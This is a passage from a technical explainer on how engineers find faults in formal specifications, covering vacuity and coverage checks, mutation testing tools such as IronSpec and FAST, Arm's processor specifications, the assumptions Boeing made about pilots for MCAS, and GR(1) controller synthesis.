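Few of the faults in Cryspen's libraries come from missing requirements. The published standards state how to decompress a number, when to reject a signature and how high a message counter may go. Cryspen's developers either copied a written requirement wrongly into the specification or implemented it wrongly in code that no proof covered. Running the admitted proofs would have exposed three of the four specification and proof faults, and extending the proofs or the tests would address most of the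 rest.

One of Symbolic Software's complaints is closer to a missing requirement. In the older signature scheme ECDSA, anyone who sees a valid signature can compute a second valid signature for the same message without knowing the key. The mathematical definition of ECDSA accepts both signatures, so a library can be proven correct against it and still accept both. This doesn't matter to most users, but Bitcoin's rules allow only one of the two because a changed signature can change a transaction's identifier. Whether this is a fault in libcrux depends on what the application requires.

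Timing is a clearer case. Cryptographic programmers write code whose running time does not depend on secret data, but an optimising compiler can reintroduce that dependence. Bhargavan acknowledges that Cryspen proves nothing about such leaks in the compiled program. As with seL4's timing channels, checking every existing proof would not reveal them, because libcrux's specification covers only what the code computes and whether it can crash. In *Verification Facade*, a study of the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for the prover, Kobeissi (2026) calls it a "scope gap" when a faithful formal model cannot cover a critical property. Bhargavan advises anyone worried about side channels to talk to Cryspen before using the library.

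## Finding contradictions, empty requirements and missing cases

A reader can find the wrong constant in libcrux's specification by comparing it with the published standard. Few specifications have such a standard to compare against, but some faults can be found without one. A specification may contradict itself, give no response to some input, or contain a requirement that cannot fail. Engineers can search for these faults automatically, using the specification alone or together with a model of the system.

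### Gaps and overlaps in tables

Tables are the easiest specifications to check in this way. Two notations for embedded systems, SCR (Software Cost Reduction) and RSML (Requirements State Machine Language), use them heavily. Engineers first used SCR for the A-7 attack aircraft, and researchers developed RSML for the collision avoidance system TCAS II.

In a simple table, each row has a condition and the response that the system must give when the condition holds. If the conditions are c₁ to cₙ, the table should pass two checks:

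- **Coverage:** c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true, so at least one row applies in every situation.
- **Consistency:** cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true for two different rows, so at most one row applies.

Suppose a pump fills a water tank that has a level sensor and a stop button.

| Row | Condition | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor works and the level is below 2 metres | on |
| 2 | The sensor works and the level is 2 metres or more | off |
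| 3 | The sensor has failed and the operator has pressed stop | off |

If w stands for "the sensor works", b for "the level is below 2 metres" and s for "the operator has pressed stop", the conditions in the three rows are w ∧ b, w ∧ ¬b and ¬w ∧ s. No two can hold together, because row 1 requires b and row 2 requires ¬b, while both require w and row 3 requires ¬w. Rows 1 and 2 together cover every case in which w is true, so the disjunction of all three conditions simplifies to w ∨ s. This is false when the sensor has failed and the operator has not pressed stop, so the table gives no response for that case.

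An engineer might fill the gap with a fourth row that turns the pump on whenever the operator has not pressed stop. The table now covers every case, but the new row overlaps row 2. If the sensor works, the tank is full and nobody has pressed stop, the table requires the pump to be both on and off. Limiting the fourth row to cases where the sensor has failed removes the overlap. Neither check can determine whether the pump should then be on, which could flood the building, or off, which could leave the tank empty.

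In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson reported running such checks on the TCAS II specification. TCAS II moves between states, for example when it starts to treat a nearby aircraft as a threat, and tables give the condition for each move. Because the system can reach far too many states to explore them all, the researchers checked the tables piece by piece and used rules of composition to extend the results to the whole specification. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report, explains that such an analysis amounts to deciding whether large Boolean expressions are always true.

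The checks found real gaps and conflicts in TCAS II, but they also produced false alarms. Some arose because the analysis treated each comparison as independently true or false. It could therefore report a conflict that requires both x − y > 1200 and x < 1200 + y, even though no numbers satisfy both. An analysis that ignores which states are reachable can also warn about situations that never occur. If most warnings are false, engineers have trouble finding the real ones.

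Newer tools use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true and can handle arithmetic, so they would rule out the conflict about x and y. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* applies one to the tables in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control software. Some tables are still hard to analyse because a row may allow a range of responses. If one row requires a motor speed between 10 and 20, and another with an overlapping condition requires one between 15 and 30, a controller can satisfy both by choosing 17. The consistency check therefore has to test whether the responses conflict as well as whether the conditions overlap.

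### Contradictions between formulas

For requirements written in temporal logic, Rozier recommends testing whether some run satisfies each formula φ, whether some run satisfies its negation ¬φ, and whether some run satisfies all the formulas for a system at once. If no run satisfies φ, nobody can build a system that meets it. If no run satisfies ¬φ, then φ is true of every possible run and forbids nothing.

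An ordinary model checker can perform these tests using a universal model, which contains every possible run. The engineer checks whether ¬φ holds in this model. Any counterexample is a run that satisfies φ, and if there is no counterexample, φ is impossible to satisfy. An engineer who skips this step may keep repairing a model that has nothing wrong with it, because an impossible requirement fails in every model and the model checker keeps returning counterexamples.

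The test catches only outright contradictions, because requirements pass if a single possible run satisfies them all. "The pump runs whenever the level is below 2 metres" and "the pump never runs at night" pass together, since the level might never be low at night. In a real tank, the level could be low at night, and the pump could not then meet both requirements. A stricter check, realizability, tests whether some system could meet the requirements whatever its environment does.

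### Vacuous requirements

A requirement can also be satisfied for a trivial reason. For example, the formula □(r → ◇a) requires that every request is eventually acknowledged, where r means "a request arrives" and a means "the system sends an acknowledgement". If an engineer misspells the name of the request signal so that no request ever occurs in the model, the model checker will confirm the formula even if the system cannot acknowledge anything.

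One can detect this by making the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing a with "false" gives □(r → ◇false), which is equivalent to □¬r, "no request ever arrives". The model satisfies this formula too, so the acknowledgement played no part in the original result. In general, a model satisfies a formula vacuously if it still satisfies the formula after some part is replaced with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.

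The algorithm has three steps:

1. Check the original formula. If it fails, the engineer already has a counterexample to study.
2. Choose a part of the formula and decide which replacement is harder to satisfy. This is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number, where the left side of an arrow counts as negated.
3. Check the new formula. If it holds, the original was vacuous. If it fails, repeat with the next part.

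In the example, r is on the left of the arrow, so it is replaced with "true". This gives □◇a, which means "acknowledgements keep coming for ever". A model that satisfies this formula may be sending acknowledgements whether or not anyone requests them, which is also worth investigating.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a broad class of temporal formulas. Only the smallest parts, here r and a, need to be tested, because a formula that still holds with a large part replaced also holds with any smaller piece of that part replaced. The method therefore takes one extra run of the model checker for each smallest part. It needs refining if the same part occurs both negated and not negated. A failed check is also useful, because it produces a run that the engineer can read to see whether it looks right. For example, a counterexample to "no request ever arrives" is a run that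 contains a request, and since the model satisfies the original formula, the system acknowledges that request in the run.

Vacuity turned out to be common in practice. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, reported that typically 20% of formulas held vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment. The figure comes from one group's experience with early drafts, so it may not apply to mature specifications or to software. Elsewhere, vacuity probably doesn't always indicate a problem. For example, a requirement about what happens when a boiler overheats is vacuous if the design prevents overheating, but the owners may still want to keep it. Still, hardware engineers evidently found the check worthwhile, since *Synthesizing Non Vacuous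 Systems* (2017) describes it as common practice in their field.

The same idea works outside temporal logic. The faulty formula for "some backup server is running", ∃x (backup(x) → running(x)), stays true when "running(x)" is replaced by "false", as long as the office contains something that isn't a backup server, such as a printer. Verifiers for ordinary programs often use a cruder version. Certora's verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, checks for vacuity by adding the statement "assert false" to each rule. This assertion should fail. If it passes, no possible run reaches it.

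Certora's *Checking Specifications* gives an example of a specification that refers to the balance of account 0. The contract rejects any query about that account, so every run aborts and the rule passes without checking anything. According to Certora, empty rules in real specifications often result from combining assumptions that are harmless separately. Certora also warns that checking for empty rules is a poor way to measure how much behaviour the rules cover, and refers users to mutation testing for that.

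Engineers who write the specification before the design have no model to check it against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* therefore looks for vacuity in the specification alone. If a specification requires both that every request be acknowledged and that no request ever arrive, the first requirement is vacuous in every system that meets the second. Rozier cautions that this version of the check misses many errors.

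### Proving expected consequences

A more demanding check is to state something that ought to follow from the specification and try to prove it. For example, the pump should be off whenever the operator has pressed stop. The proof fails because row 1 turns the pump on if the sensor works and the level is low, regardless of the button. The stop button therefore works only when the sensor has failed or the tank is already full. Coverage and consistency checks cannot expose this fault, because row 1 gives a clear and unique response.

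*Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) describes how Arm used this approach on its specification of v8-M, an architecture for the small processors in internet-connected devices. Arm's processor architecture was in 21.3 billion chips made in 2017, and proofs about software often depend on a specification of the processor. CompCert's proof, for example, relied on a processor model that left out a 16-bit limit. Corrections to another Arm specification had changed 12% of its lines, according to Reid's doctoral thesis, *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), which includes the earlier paper.

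The v8-M specification consists of an executable formal description of more than 15,000 lines and a set of rules in English. Arm had already tested the formal part extensively with its processor tests. But such tests compare a specification with an implementation, so they pass if both are wrong in the same way. Reid therefore wrote a second, much shorter description of features that affect the whole design, such as security and fault handling, where people find it hardest to think of every combination. It does not cover what individual instructions such as ADD compute.

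One of the English rules concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops executing instructions because of a fault it cannot report. The rule lists four ways out: a cold reset, a warm reset, entry to the debugging state, and interruption by a more urgent event. Reid turned this into a property of a single processor step. If the processor is in lockup before the step but not after it, then one of these four happened during the step. A tool translated the specification and the property into a formula for an SMT solver, which either proved the property or returned a counterexample.

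Reid also tried the method on a bug that the architects had recently found, in which the processor sometimes failed to record which of its two stacks it had been using when a fault interrupted it. Reid asked the architects to explain how they could tell that the bug had occurred, without describing the bug itself. Reid used their answer to write a property about what the processor must record, and the solver found a counterexample that the architects recognised as a possible symptom. After they proposed a repair, the solver proved the property.

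A failed proof shows only that the specification conflicts with the property it was expected to satisfy, and either can be wrong. Reid expected that one event could interrupt another only if it was more urgent. The solver found an exception, in which a new fault occurs while the processor is returning from an earlier one, so Reid changed the property. In another case, the English text wrongly said that entering lockup leaves certain records unchanged, which had been true of the previous version of the architecture.

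Altogether, Reid found 12 bugs in the formal part and nine problems in the English text. Two of the 12 affected security. The most serious was in the version without security extensions, which should treat every memory access as non-secure but in one case treated an access as secure. Arm fixed all 12. The bugs had not affected any processors, partly because hardware teams also had the English text and the tests, but they could have misled anyone who relied on the formal part for a proof.

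The results are stronger as a search for bugs than as a guarantee. Of 315 proof attempts, 299 succeeded, three failed and 13 timed out. Seven of the 13 concerned invariants that every step of the processor should preserve. The proofs about single steps assume that all the invariants hold beforehand, so Reid does not yet regard those proofs as sound.

When a rule was ambiguous, Reid would typically formalise several readings, check which one the specification satisfied, and ask the architects whether that reading was intended. This carries a further risk, because a reading chosen for agreeing with the specification may share the specification's mistake. The method therefore depends heavily on the architects' answer.

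### The specification of Arm's Realm Management Monitor

Arm has since published a specification for the Realm Management Monitor, security software in its Confidential Computing Architecture. This architecture lets programs run in protected environments called Realms. The monitor manages all the Realms on a machine, so anyone who uses a Realm has to trust the monitor.

Arm specifies the monitor's interfaces with pairs of preconditions and postconditions. According to *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024), Arm's engineers automatically generate test harnesses from these pairs and use CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to check the code against the conditions. The researchers repeated the checks with a second model checker, ESBMC, and reproduced the failures found with CBMC. Arm has also applied theorem proving and model checking to the specification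 itself. Even so, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Arm CCA's Formally Verified Specification* (2026) is about inconsistencies in it.

A specification can have such faults even if the code meets every pair, because checking each command separately does not show whether the commands work together. Suppose one command takes a memory page from a Realm and must mark the page "released", while the command that assigns memory to a Realm requires the page to be marked "free". If no command changes "released" to "free", the monitor can satisfy both contracts and still run out of memory, because no page can be assigned twice. Trying to prove that a Realm's old memory can be used again would expose the fault.

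A contradiction inside a single precondition is worse for the proof because it lets any code pass. The harness checks only inputs that satisfy the precondition, and no input does. Adding "assert false" after the call would reveal this vacuity, because that assertion would pass too.

### Omissions that pass every check

Most of these checks become easier to pass as a specification gets shorter. Deleting a requirement never creates a contradiction, and a deleted requirement cannot be vacuous, so an empty specification passes the checks for contradictions and vacuity.

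A coverage check can detect that a row has been deleted from a complete table, but it only checks combinations of the conditions the table mentions. A pump table with two rows, "below 2 metres: on" and "2 metres or more: off", covers every water level without overlap. It passes the check despite having no row for a failed sensor or a pressed button, because neither is among its conditions. The reversal fault in TCAS II passed for a similar reason. When two aircraft at nearly the same altitude both descended, the system did have a response, which was to keep the existing advice.

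An omission of this kind shows up only when somebody thinks of an expected consequence and checks it. Reid drew on the English rules, recent bugs and conversations with the architects to find such consequences, but some of what the architects wanted was hard to formalise. Reid writes that it is not clear how to formalise statements about the architecture's security properties, although v8-M was designed largely to improve security. For the pump, the consequence about the stop button takes one line to write, and a solver can refute it in a fraction of a second, but nothing in the two-row table would prompt an engineer to write it.

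## Measuring which wrong programs a specification lets through

If a program already exists, engineers can use it to look for omissions in the specification without thinking of each one first. They make a small change to the program, creating a "mutant", and run the proof again. If the proof fails, the specification has "killed" the mutant. If the proof still succeeds, the mutant has survived, either because the change doesn't affect what the program does or because the specification allows the new behavior. Programmers have judged test suites in the same way since the 1970s, running tests instead of a proof.

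### Five mutants of the largest-element function

The earlier function returns the largest element of a list. It sets m to the first element, then copies each larger element it meets into m. Its contract can have one, two or all three of these clauses: the result is at least as large as every element, the result is in the list, and the list is unchanged.

| Mutant | Change to the program | One clause | Two clauses | Three clauses |
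|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Copies an element into m when it is smaller | killed | killed | killed |
| Early stop | Never looks at the last element | killed | killed | killed |
| Zero start | Sets m to 0 at the beginning | survives | killed | killed |
| Swapped copy | Copies m over the larger element | survives | survives | killed |
| Or equal | Also copies an element that equals m | survives | survives | survives |
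| **Score** | | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **4 of 4** |

"Zero start" gives the right answer unless every element is negative. For −5 and −3 it returns 0, which is not in the list. "Swapped copy" turns the list 3, 7, 5 into 3, 3, 3 and returns 3, so it satisfies the first two clauses by overwriting the list. "Or equal" behaves like the original, because copying an equal number changes nothing. No specification could or should kill it, so the score excludes it.

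The score depends on the choice of mutants. If Smallest and Early stop had been the only mutants, the one-clause contract would have scored 100%. Someone also has to recognise the equivalent mutants, and no algorithm can do that for all programs.

Loop invariants can also distort the score. If the programmer had added the invariant "m is in the list", the proof for Zero start would fail at the first step, even with the one-clause contract. The mutant would then count as killed, although the contract allows the mutant's behavior. Ji tested two verified projects with mutants in *Finding False Assurance* and acknowledges that such failures can hide gaps.

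Newer tools try to reduce the manual work. *MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that makes the changes to Dafny programs automatically. Its developers ran it on 794 programs and identified five weak specifications by inspecting some of the surviving mutants. The tool in *DafnyCert* (2026) reports a specification as weak only if it finds both a surviving mutant and a permitted input for which the mutant and the original give different outputs. For Zero start, the list −5, −3 is such an input. Or equal has no such input, so the tool would never report it. But a different output may still be acceptable, for example when the owners accept either position of a largest element that occurs twice. Researchers have also begun to use mutants on specifications that language models helped to write, as in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026).

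### A specification that accepted broken code

Sometimes every mutant survives. CertiK, a company that audits blockchain software, used the Move Prover, a verifier for the smart-contract language Move, to check a contract that creates a new coin. The specification required the owner to hold the permission to mint coins after the set-up function finished, and the prover accepted the code. The auditors then changed the function to destroy the permission, and the prover still accepted it. It even accepted "false" as a postcondition.

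The cause was one line in the specification of a library that the contract used. At the time, the prover could not express which address one of the library's functions returns, so the specification stated that the function always returns address 0. The contract's owner had a different address, and the library stops with an error if the returned address doesn't match the owner's. The prover therefore derived that the set-up function always stops with an error. The postcondition applied only to successful runs, so it held vacuously.

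The library's developers have since corrected the line. CertiK now routinely uses the Move Prover's option to search for contradictory assumptions, but warns that this search misses some contradictions. The company therefore also recommends breaking the code on purpose and confirming that verification fails in the expected way.

### Changing the specification instead

IronSpec, by Goldweber and colleagues, mutates the specification and leaves the program unchanged. Suppose a function should return the larger of x and y, but its postcondition is "the result is at least x or at least y". Replacing "or" with "and" gives a stronger specification. The correct program also meets this one, so the proof still succeeds. Comparing the two specifications shows the developer that the original wrongly allowed a result smaller than one of the inputs.

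IronSpec discards mutants that hold vacuously, as well as those equivalent to or weaker than the original specification, since the program already meets them. It runs the full proof with each remaining mutant and shows the developer only the strongest ones that verify. A solver can often compare two specifications automatically because they are logical formulas, while comparing two programs is much harder.

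IronSpec's other two techniques don't need a program or its correctness proof. A sanity checker reads each contract and flags it if the postconditions ignore an input or leave part of the output unconstrained. In a "spec-testing proof", a developer chooses an input and output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them. For example, a specification for sorting should reject 42, 500 as the result of sorting 42, 1, 500. If the developer can't prove that it does, they try to prove that it accepts this output. That second proof succeeds if the specification requires only ascending order, which confirms the fault.

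Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. Six were their own, with deliberate faults, and two came from an earlier study of faulty specifications. The other six belonged to real open-source projects, and all six had faults:

| Project | Purpose | Faults | First hint came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat | Solves logical formulas | 2 | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0 | Defines rules for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Sanity checker |
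| AWS Encryption SDK | Encrypts and decrypts data | 2 | Sanity checker |
| QBFT | Gets computers to agree on the next block of a blockchain | 3 | Spec-testing proofs |
| Distributed Validator | Lets several computers act as one Ethereum validator | 1 | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd | Serves files over a network | 1 | Mutation |

The projects' developers confirmed all ten faults. In Amazon's library, an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. A server that always returned an error would also have passed for two of daisy-nfsd's operations, a gap its developers already knew about. In the five cases that began with the sanity checker, the existing code seemed to be correct. But as with IronFleet's repeated requests, a later change could break the code without the verifier detecting it.

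The faults in QBFT's specification hid one another. The specification let an attacker who controls some of the computers put honest computers' signatures into a message without ever having received them, which is impossible for a real attacker. It also stopped the attacker from reusing some signatures it had received, although a real attacker could reuse them. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the proof failed, and they found a run that violated the protocol's safety property.

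Mutation needed the most computation of the three techniques and gave the least reliable hints. For QBFT and the Distributed Validator, the runs took between 80 and 191 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers. Goldweber and colleagues classed 13 of the 61 surviving mutants as false alarms. All 13 came from the real projects, which had only 25 survivors, so about half of the warnings there were false. The sanity checker has about 300 lines of code and never runs a verifier, yet it led to the discovery of half of the faults.

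### Using existing tests as a referee

A surviving mutant doesn't show whether its difference from the original code matters to anyone. Ji's tool, FAST, uses the project's existing tests to try to find out. It changes the code, then runs both the proof and the tests. Ideally, different people write the specification, the code and the tests from the same requirements, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

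| Proof | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fail | The specification leaves out something that the tests check |
| succeeds | pass, and they cover the change | The owners accept the difference |
| succeeds | pass, but they don't cover the change | Unclear, so a person must decide |
| fails | pass | The tests may be incomplete |
| fails | fail | Both work as expected |

Ji first applied FAST to the Diem Payment Network, about 2,000 lines of smart-contract code for a digital currency. FAST found 404 places where it could change the code, and 16 mutants still passed verification. Eight of these failed the tests and eight passed. All eight that failed and five that passed revealed omissions in the specification, which gives the total of 13 blind spots. The other three were harmless. One was equivalent to the original, and two changed numbers that the specification deliberately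 leaves open.

One of the 13 could have had serious consequences. Each Diem account has a sequence number that must rise by one with every transaction, so that nobody can submit an old transaction again. A mutant that added zero instead of one passed verification. A unit test caught the mutant. The developers added the missing postcondition and fixed the other 12.

The second project was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol, which encrypts web traffic. It has 6,772 places to change, too many to try every combination, so FAST used a strategy from fuzzers. It kept the mutants that caused fewer verification errors than their predecessors, or new errors, and changed those further. After 72 hours, 348 mutants had survived. Ji examined 22, prioritizing those that failed tests, and concluded that 21 revealed blind spots. One of these mutants reversed a check for missing data, so the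 program would crash if it reached that line, but neither the proof nor the tests detected the change.

The 21 blind spots in s2n are less certain than the 13 in Diem. No test covered six of the 21, so those six rest on Ji's own judgement. When Ji finished the thesis in 2023, Amazon's developers had acknowledged the reports but not yet released fixes. Ji did not choose the 22 s2n cases at random, so finding 21 blind spots among them is weak evidence about the other 326 survivors. Ji could tell from the tests whether a gap was intentional in ten of the 16 Diem cases and 16 of the 22 s2n cases.

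### Completeness without a program

Hardware engineers have a definition of completeness that doesn't refer to any particular design. A set of properties P is complete if any two circuits that satisfy it produce the same outputs whenever they receive the same inputs:

P(I, O) ∧ P(I′, O′) ∧ I = I′ ⇒ O = O′

where I and O are the inputs and outputs of one circuit over time, and I′ and O′ are those of the other.

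Große, Kühne and Drechsler, in *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking*, use a one-bit memory as an example. When its "write" signal is on, the memory should store the input bit and show it one step later. If this is the only property, the specification is incomplete because it allows a circuit to either keep or flip the old bit when "write" is off. A second property, that the bit stays the same while "write" is off, rules out flipping. Engineers must also specify the starting value.

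*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) automates the search for such "forgotten cases". The method translates the properties into a small checking circuit whose result is 1 as long as they all hold. It then makes two copies of this circuit that share every signal except the output under study. If both results can be 1 while that output differs between the copies at some moment, the properties do not determine its value at that moment. The search needs no design, so engineers can run it before one exists.

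Comparing all possible circuits in one go takes too much computation for realistic designs. Bormann (2009), in *Complete Functional Verification*, splits the circuit's behaviour into operations, such as reading one value from memory. One property describes each operation: the state in which it starts, the inputs that trigger it, the outputs it produces and the state in which it ends. The checker then tests three things:

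1. The state in which each operation ends is one in which the next can start.
2. After each operation, some operation covers every possible input.
3. Each property fixes the outputs for its own stretch of time, and these stretches join up without gaps.

It follows by induction that for every sequence of inputs there is a chain of operations that fixes every output.

This definition can force engineers to specify too much. Many circuits have data lines whose values matter only while another signal marks them as valid. The rest of the time they may carry anything, and designers choose whatever saves power or space. A strictly complete specification would have to fix those values too, so harmless changes to them would make the proof fail. Bormann therefore lets engineers declare when an output must be determined, for example only when a read has finished. Claessen's method has a similar annotation.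 But these exceptions are unproved statements of intent, and one that is too broad can hide a real omission.

Große and colleagues found both kinds of gap when they checked a small processor with a related method that also uses the design. The properties did not specify the carry bit after a logical operation, which was a real omission. They also did not specify what happens when the program counter passes its last address, but the original specification left that to the programmer, so Große and colleagues excluded the case.

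Bormann reports that, in several commercial projects, engineers found no further bugs in a module once its properties had passed the check. Bormann helped to develop the product, so this is not independent evidence. The method also takes a lot of expert time. According to Bormann's slides on the same work, an expert verifies 2,000 to 4,000 lines of design code a month, and becoming an expert may take two years.

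### Completeness in aircraft certification

DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, normally has engineers derive tests from the requirements. For more critical software, they must also measure how much of the code those tests execute. Code that no test reaches may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. Measuring this coverage is therefore one of the few routine checks that can reveal an omission in the requirements.

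A proof executes nothing, so there is no coverage to measure. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods published with DO-178C in 2011, asks for other evidence when proofs replace these tests. Engineers must show that:

- the analysis fully covers each requirement, with justified assumptions;
- the set of requirements is complete with respect to the intended function;
- the code has no unintended flows of data between inputs and outputs;
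- the code contains nothing extraneous.

A set of requirements counts as complete if it specifies an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. The first half of this definition resembles the coverage check on tables and has the same weaknesses. It ignores conditions that nobody listed, and it accepts wrong responses, as with TCAS II. The "intended function" is not a formal object, so people still have to judge whether the requirements match it. The last two demands help with a different kind of omission, code behaviour that no requirement covers.

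### Requirements that the program also ignores

The main objection to mutation is that it compares the specification with the existing program, so it cannot reveal a requirement missing from both. For example, the earlier password check leaks the password through its running time. A mutant that always compares every character would be safer, but it returns the same answers, so an engineer who looks only at outputs would class it as equivalent and discard it.

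A faulty program can make a faulty specification score well. If the owners wanted an error for an empty array, the earlier specification that required −1 would still kill a mutant that reports the error, and the specification's score would rise. The project's tests don't help in such cases, because the original program has to pass them too.

Completeness checks that need no program partly address this problem. They cannot determine the right output, but they reveal cases for which nobody has specified one, even if the program and all its mutants handle those cases the same way. However, complete verification still misses some bugs, including mistakes that are in both the design and the properties, according to Bormann's slides.

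Spec-testing proofs go further, because the expected results come from a person rather than the code. People who were not experts in QBFT wrote such proofs for it and found faults that its developers had missed. CertiK similarly advises starting from behaviour that the specification should rule out and adding it to the code. Both methods require someone to have the right expectation and the specification to have terms for stating it. Nobody could write a spec-testing proof about the password check's running time until the specification included time.

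## Testing the assumptions about the environment

Mutation and completeness checks test the specification S. But the proof S, K ⊢ R also depends on the domain knowledge K, and it doesn't guarantee the requirement R if K is false. Engineers therefore need ways to check whether K is true and to limit the damage when it isn't.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a software function called MCAS that moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It worked in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

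After two crashes killed 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
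- The pilot would take immediate action to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions in its functional hazard assessment, which classifies failures by severity, and told the NTSB that it did so for all its models. The assumption about immediate action closely follows the wording of a flight-test guide from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified an unintended activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the design, procedure and training requirements had to be.

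Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a cause of this movement. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

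In the accidents, the crews had to deal with all of this at once. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered every push until the last few. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew apparently disconnected the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but only after the second push. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, they later reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely, but they too disconnected the motor only after several pushes.

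Boeing had written down this part of K and tested it, but its simulation lacked the other alarms. Pilots may well respond promptly to a moving stabiliser when nothing else seems wrong. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and did not try to judge the pilots. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly consider every alert that could accompany the failure.

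### Whether any system could meet the specification

Engineers can examine some assumptions before they build anything. A specification is realizable if some system can meet its guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. Researchers treat this as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies

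A → G

where A stands for the assumptions and G for the guarantees. If the system has a strategy that always wins, a synthesis tool can turn that strategy into a controller, so nobody has to write the program by hand. Many tools use a restricted form called GR(1), described by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, because synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic can take far too much computation.

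The earlier requirements, that the pump run whenever the level is low and that it never run at night, are not realizable together. An engineer could make them realizable by adding the assumption that the level never drops below 2 metres at night. The tool will then produce a controller even if the assumption is false for the real tank.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) observe in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* that engineers typically add assumptions only as they need them. This keeps the list short, but an assumption may be there because the guarantee fails without it, not because anyone has checked that it holds.

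### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The specification A → G is also true whenever the assumptions A are false, so a controller can satisfy it by making its environment break an assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

In an example adapted from theirs, a client sends requests to a server, and the specification has two assumptions and one guarantee:

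- **Assumption 1:** □◇r, requests keep coming for ever.
- **Assumption 2:** after a request, the client does not send another until the server has granted one.
- **Guarantee:** □(r → ◇g), the server eventually grants every request.

A server that grants every request satisfies this specification. So does a server that never grants anything, because the client then cannot keep both assumptions:

| What the client does | Assumption 1 | Assumption 2 |
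|---|---|---|
| Never sends a request | broken | kept |
| Sends one and waits | broken | kept |
| Sends another without a grant | may be kept | broken |

GR(1) tools rule out some such controllers by requiring the system to keep any guarantee about individual steps for as long as the environment keeps its own assumptions about individual steps. The silent server would lose if the guarantee required a grant in the next step. But the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, so no single step breaks it and the server still wins.

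Real tools produce controllers like this. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) wrote a specification for a robot that must keep travelling between two corners of a small maze. A second robot uses the same narrow passage, and the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that waits for the second robot to leave its corner, moves the first robot into that corner and keeps it there forever. The second robot can no longer make its visits, so the assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more of the first robot.

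A check called well-separation detects specifications that allow this. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the idea in *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010). An environment is well-separated if no system can force it to break its assumptions from any reachable state. Conner, Luzier and colleagues explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) that the check replaces all the system's guarantees with an impossible goal, such as □◇false. The system can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from some reachable state, the specification is not well-separated. The vacuity check on formulas also replaced a part with "false", but here this exposes a fault in the assumptions.

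The silent server wins this modified game, so the client–server specification fails the check. One repair is to weaken the first assumption to require only that, infinitely often, the client either sends a request or is waiting for a grant. A client that waits forever then satisfies both assumptions, and the silent server loses the original game because it never grants the request.

Two assumptions can each look harmless and still fail together. A user guide from Tel Aviv University gives five assumptions about a robot that carries cargo, including that the robot always eventually reaches a station and that its position relative to the station does not change while the motor is off. A controller can stop the motor between stations, and then the robot never reaches one. The university's tool finds a smallest set of assumptions that causes the problem, which here is these two.

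Maoz and Ringert (2016) ran the check on 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and concluded that failures are common. A failure means only that some controller could exploit the assumptions, so a particular controller built from the same specification may still behave well.

Researchers have also changed the synthesis method. Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point in a run, the environment can still fulfil its "eventually" assumptions. In the maze, their method produces a robot that waits its turn. The worst-case computation grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, similarly synthesise controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding.

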